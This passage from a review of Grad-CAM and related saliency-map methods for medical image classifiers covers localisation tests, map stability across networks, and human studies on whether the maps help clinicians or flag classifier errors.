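XRAI, which ranks whole regions of the image by their effect on the prediction, was the only method that beat the average outline. Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average outline on pneumothorax and scored lower than it on pneumonia, so marking where pneumonia usually appears would have matched the true boxes better than Grad-CAM did. Arun and colleagues recommend using a detection or segmentation network when the aim is to locate disease.

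They also tested whether retraining the same kind of network produces similar maps. Their two Inception v3 networks detected pneumothorax about equally well, with AUCs of 0.889 and 0.907, but the similarity between the networks' Grad-CAM maps, measured by SSIM, fell below the researchers' minimum of 0.5. The pneumonia maps met that minimum. When the researchers compared Inception v3 with DenseNet-121, the pneumothorax maps again fell below the minimum and the pneumonia maps again met it.

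Two networks can use different evidence to reach the same diagnosis, so a failure here doesn't prove that either map is wrong. The failure would still matter in a hospital, where a software update could move the bright area on a patient's X-ray without changing the diagnosis.

Grad-CAM passed the randomization test on both datasets, but only narrowly on pneumothorax. A method passed if the similarity between the trained and random networks' maps was below the average similarity between maps of different X-rays. For pneumothorax, these figures were 0.430 and 0.435.

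### Asking people which map they prefer

Experts' opinions of maps are harder to interpret than their outlines. In *Comparative evaluation of CAM methods for enhancing explainability in veterinary radiography* (2025), Dusza, Banzato and colleagues showed three veterinarians X-rays of dogs with maps from 11 methods. For each X-ray, the veterinarians chose the best map and rated it from 1 to 5. They then rated how similar each of the other maps was to their favourite.

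The average scores ranged from 1.86 for XGrad-CAM to 2.57 for EigenGradCAM, a version of Eigen-CAM that also uses gradients. Dusza and colleagues interpret these scores as moderate usefulness and conclude that the maps didn't substantially improve diagnostic confidence. But the scores mainly measure similarity to a favourite map, and the questionnaire they describe included no questions about confidence and didn't require the veterinarians to diagnose with and without a map.

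The ratings also appear to have been noisy. Agreement between the veterinarians was low to moderate, with rank correlations of 0.12 to 0.38. The classifier was a ResNet-18, so Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM should produce the same map from its last feature map, but their average scores were 2.07, 2.18 and 1.86. Either the software computed the maps from another layer, or the veterinarians gave different scores to identical maps.

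Eigen-CAM had the second-highest average, and the veterinarians often chose it as the best method. Its map is the same for every diagnosis, so their preference can't have depended on how well the map explained a particular one.

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) used a similar preference as a measure of trust. They told 13 people with no knowledge of deep learning which class an image showed, and asked which of two maps better described the object. Grad-CAM++ got 109.69 points, Grad-CAM got 56.08, and "same" got 84.23. The researchers concluded that Grad-CAM++ inspires more trust in the classifier. But the question was about the object, so people could answer it without considering whether the classifier was reliable.

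### Testing what people can do with a map

Selvaraju and colleagues chose photographs that contained objects of exactly two classes, drew a map for one of the classes, and asked 43 online workers which class it showed. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, which adds fine detail from Guided Backpropagation to Grad-CAM's coarse map, and 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation alone. Guessing would give 50%, so Guided Grad-CAM helped, but the workers still misread nearly four in ten of its maps.

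In a second experiment, 54 workers compared maps from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16 and judged which network was more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favoured VGG-16, the average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

The workers could pick the better network from its maps, but Grad-CAM added little to what they could already do with Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights, so the workers may have been responding partly to sharper or cleaner pictures. The researchers also used only images that both networks had classified correctly. This stopped the workers from favouring the network with the right answer, but it also meant they never had to recognize a mistake.

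*HIVE* (2021) tests that ability in studies with nearly 1,000 participants and four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM. The explanations led people to trust even wrong predictions, and didn't differ enough between correct and incorrect ones for people to tell them apart.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE's ratings are unreliable because people had to score vague qualities on a fine scale. It also argues that HIVE presents prototypes, the learned examples some networks compare an image with, differently from how those networks use them. The second criticism doesn't apply to Grad-CAM. Unreliable ratings could hide a real difference between maps for right and wrong answers, but they don't easily explain why people trusted wrong predictions.

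The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The last increase wasn't statistically significant, even though the neurosurgeons saw the maps last and could have improved with practice. The result is only indirect evidence about Grad-CAM because SmoothGrad, unlike Grad-CAM, traces gradients all the way back to the pixels.

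The review also describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations as understandable and trustworthy. Such ratings can't show whether the maps improve diagnoses.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every image once, so some of the improvement may have come from memory or a second look. A heatmap over a tumour also indicates the classifier's prediction, so showing the prediction alone might have helped as much. The maps were unusually accurate, with peaks inside the lesion in 91% of cases, and less accurate maps might not help.

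### Plausible maps for wrong answers

People who trust a prediction because its map looks sensible assume that wrong predictions tend to come with odd maps. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this assumption in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then evaluated them on other NIH patients, on CheXpert and on VinDr-CXR, a dataset from two hospitals in Hanoi.

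To measure plausibility, the researchers divided the share of a map's brightness inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. A uniform map scores 1. They then calculated how well this score separated correct reports from false alarms among the findings the classifier had reported as present. They did the same for the classifier's confidence, measured by how far its output was from the decision threshold. An AUC of 0.5 means a score is no better than chance. The table shows the results for DenseNet-121 with Grad-CAM.

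| Test data | Share of reported findings that were false alarms | AUC of map plausibility | AUC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 64% | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| CheXpert | 47% | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| VinDr-CXR | 57% | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The maps looked reasonable whether the classifier was right or wrong. Median plausibility was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct reports and false alarms, and fewer than 3% of maps scored below 1. If 97% of each kind of report have a plausible map, seeing one doesn't change the chance that a report is correct, which would stay at 43% on VinDr-CXR.

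Chapagai and colleagues attribute this to how the class score is computed. For a network like DenseNet-121, the map only shows, by location, the evidence that already makes up the score. A confident false positive needs strong evidence for the disease, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a true positive. For example, a shadow that the network misclassifies as pneumonia produces a bright area on the lung.

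Combining map plausibility with confidence didn't help either. When the researchers fitted the combination on NIH data, adding the map raised the AUC for detecting errors by no more than 0.011 at any site, even at the upper end of the uncertainty range. On VinDr-CXR, it lowered DenseNet-121's AUC by 0.023. More plausible maps were associated with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi, so the rule fitted at NIH adjusted predictions of error in the wrong direction in Hanoi.

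However, the plausibility score is crude because it counts a bright area anywhere in the chest as plausible, even one over the wrong lung, which a radiologist might notice. The study had no human readers, so it doesn't show that radiologists would do as badly. But HIVE's results and a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) suggest they may not do much better. According to Chapagai and colleagues, that study found that showing clinicians explanations didn't offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

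### Odd maps for correct answers

The opposite mistake is to reject a prediction because its map is bright in the wrong place. In Saporta and colleagues' study, the network detected support devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's peak fell on the device in only 35.7% of the cases the network got right. A radiologist who dismissed every detection with a misplaced peak would have rejected nearly two-thirds of the correct ones.

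Chapagai and colleagues' vision transformer also often reported a finding correctly while its Grad-CAM map peaked elsewhere. Among the outlined CheXpert findings that it correctly reported, the peak fell inside the outline in only 15.1%. The figure for DenseNet-121 was 68.7%, although the two networks ranked X-rays almost equally well. Grad-CAM suits the transformer poorly, and its maps agreed only weakly with those of two other explanation methods.

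A misplaced bright area may come from the coarse grid or from Grad-CAM's averaging. Even if the network used something outside the lesion, such as a chest tube, its diagnosis can still be correct. The map would be a reason to check how the network performs on patients without tubes, but it wouldn't show that this patient's lung is healthy.

### Using maps to investigate errors

Maps are more useful to developers who already know that a classifier has made mistakes and want to find out why. Selvaraju and colleagues used them this way on their classifier for distinguishing doctors from nurses. They raised its test accuracy from 82% to 90% by correcting the gender imbalance in its training images.

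They also examined images that VGG-16 had misclassified, drawing one map for the correct class and another for the predicted class. Some of the mistakes came from ambiguous ImageNet categories. The researchers remark that, with Grad-CAM, "these mistakes seem justifiable". The maps help a developer who knows the correct label understand the error, but they could make a wrong answer more convincing to a user who doesn't know the label.

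*A histopathology image–based computer-aided classification study for oral squamous cell carcinoma* (2026) uses Grad-CAM only for transparency and error analysis, and warns readers not to treat the highlighted regions as tumour boundaries.

Maps can also suggest problems that nobody has noticed yet. In 9% of *PulmoX-Net*'s maps, the clinicians who reviewed them saw signs that the classifier was responding to image artefacts, even though it had classified every image correctly. A developer could cover those artefacts and see whether the predictions change. If they don't, the developer has lost little time, whereas a doctor who acts on a misleading map may treat a patient wrongly.

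Chapagai and colleagues recommend monitoring a deployed classifier by its confidence rather than by the plausibility of its maps. On VinDr-CXR, keeping only the most confident half of DenseNet-121's reports lowered the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most plausible maps lowered it to 50.3%. On the NIH data, selecting by map plausibility slightly raised the share.

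The maps did help to detect missed findings when the researchers refitted the combination with labelled cases from each hospital. On CheXpert, adding map plausibility to confidence raised the AUC by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer. But a hospital would need its own labelled X-rays to do this, and Chapagai and colleagues think those X-rays would be better used to adjust the classifier's decision thresholds. With the thresholds set at NIH, DenseNet-121 detected only 0.8% of edema (fluid in the lungs) cases on CheXpert, although it still ranked X-rays with edema well above those without it.
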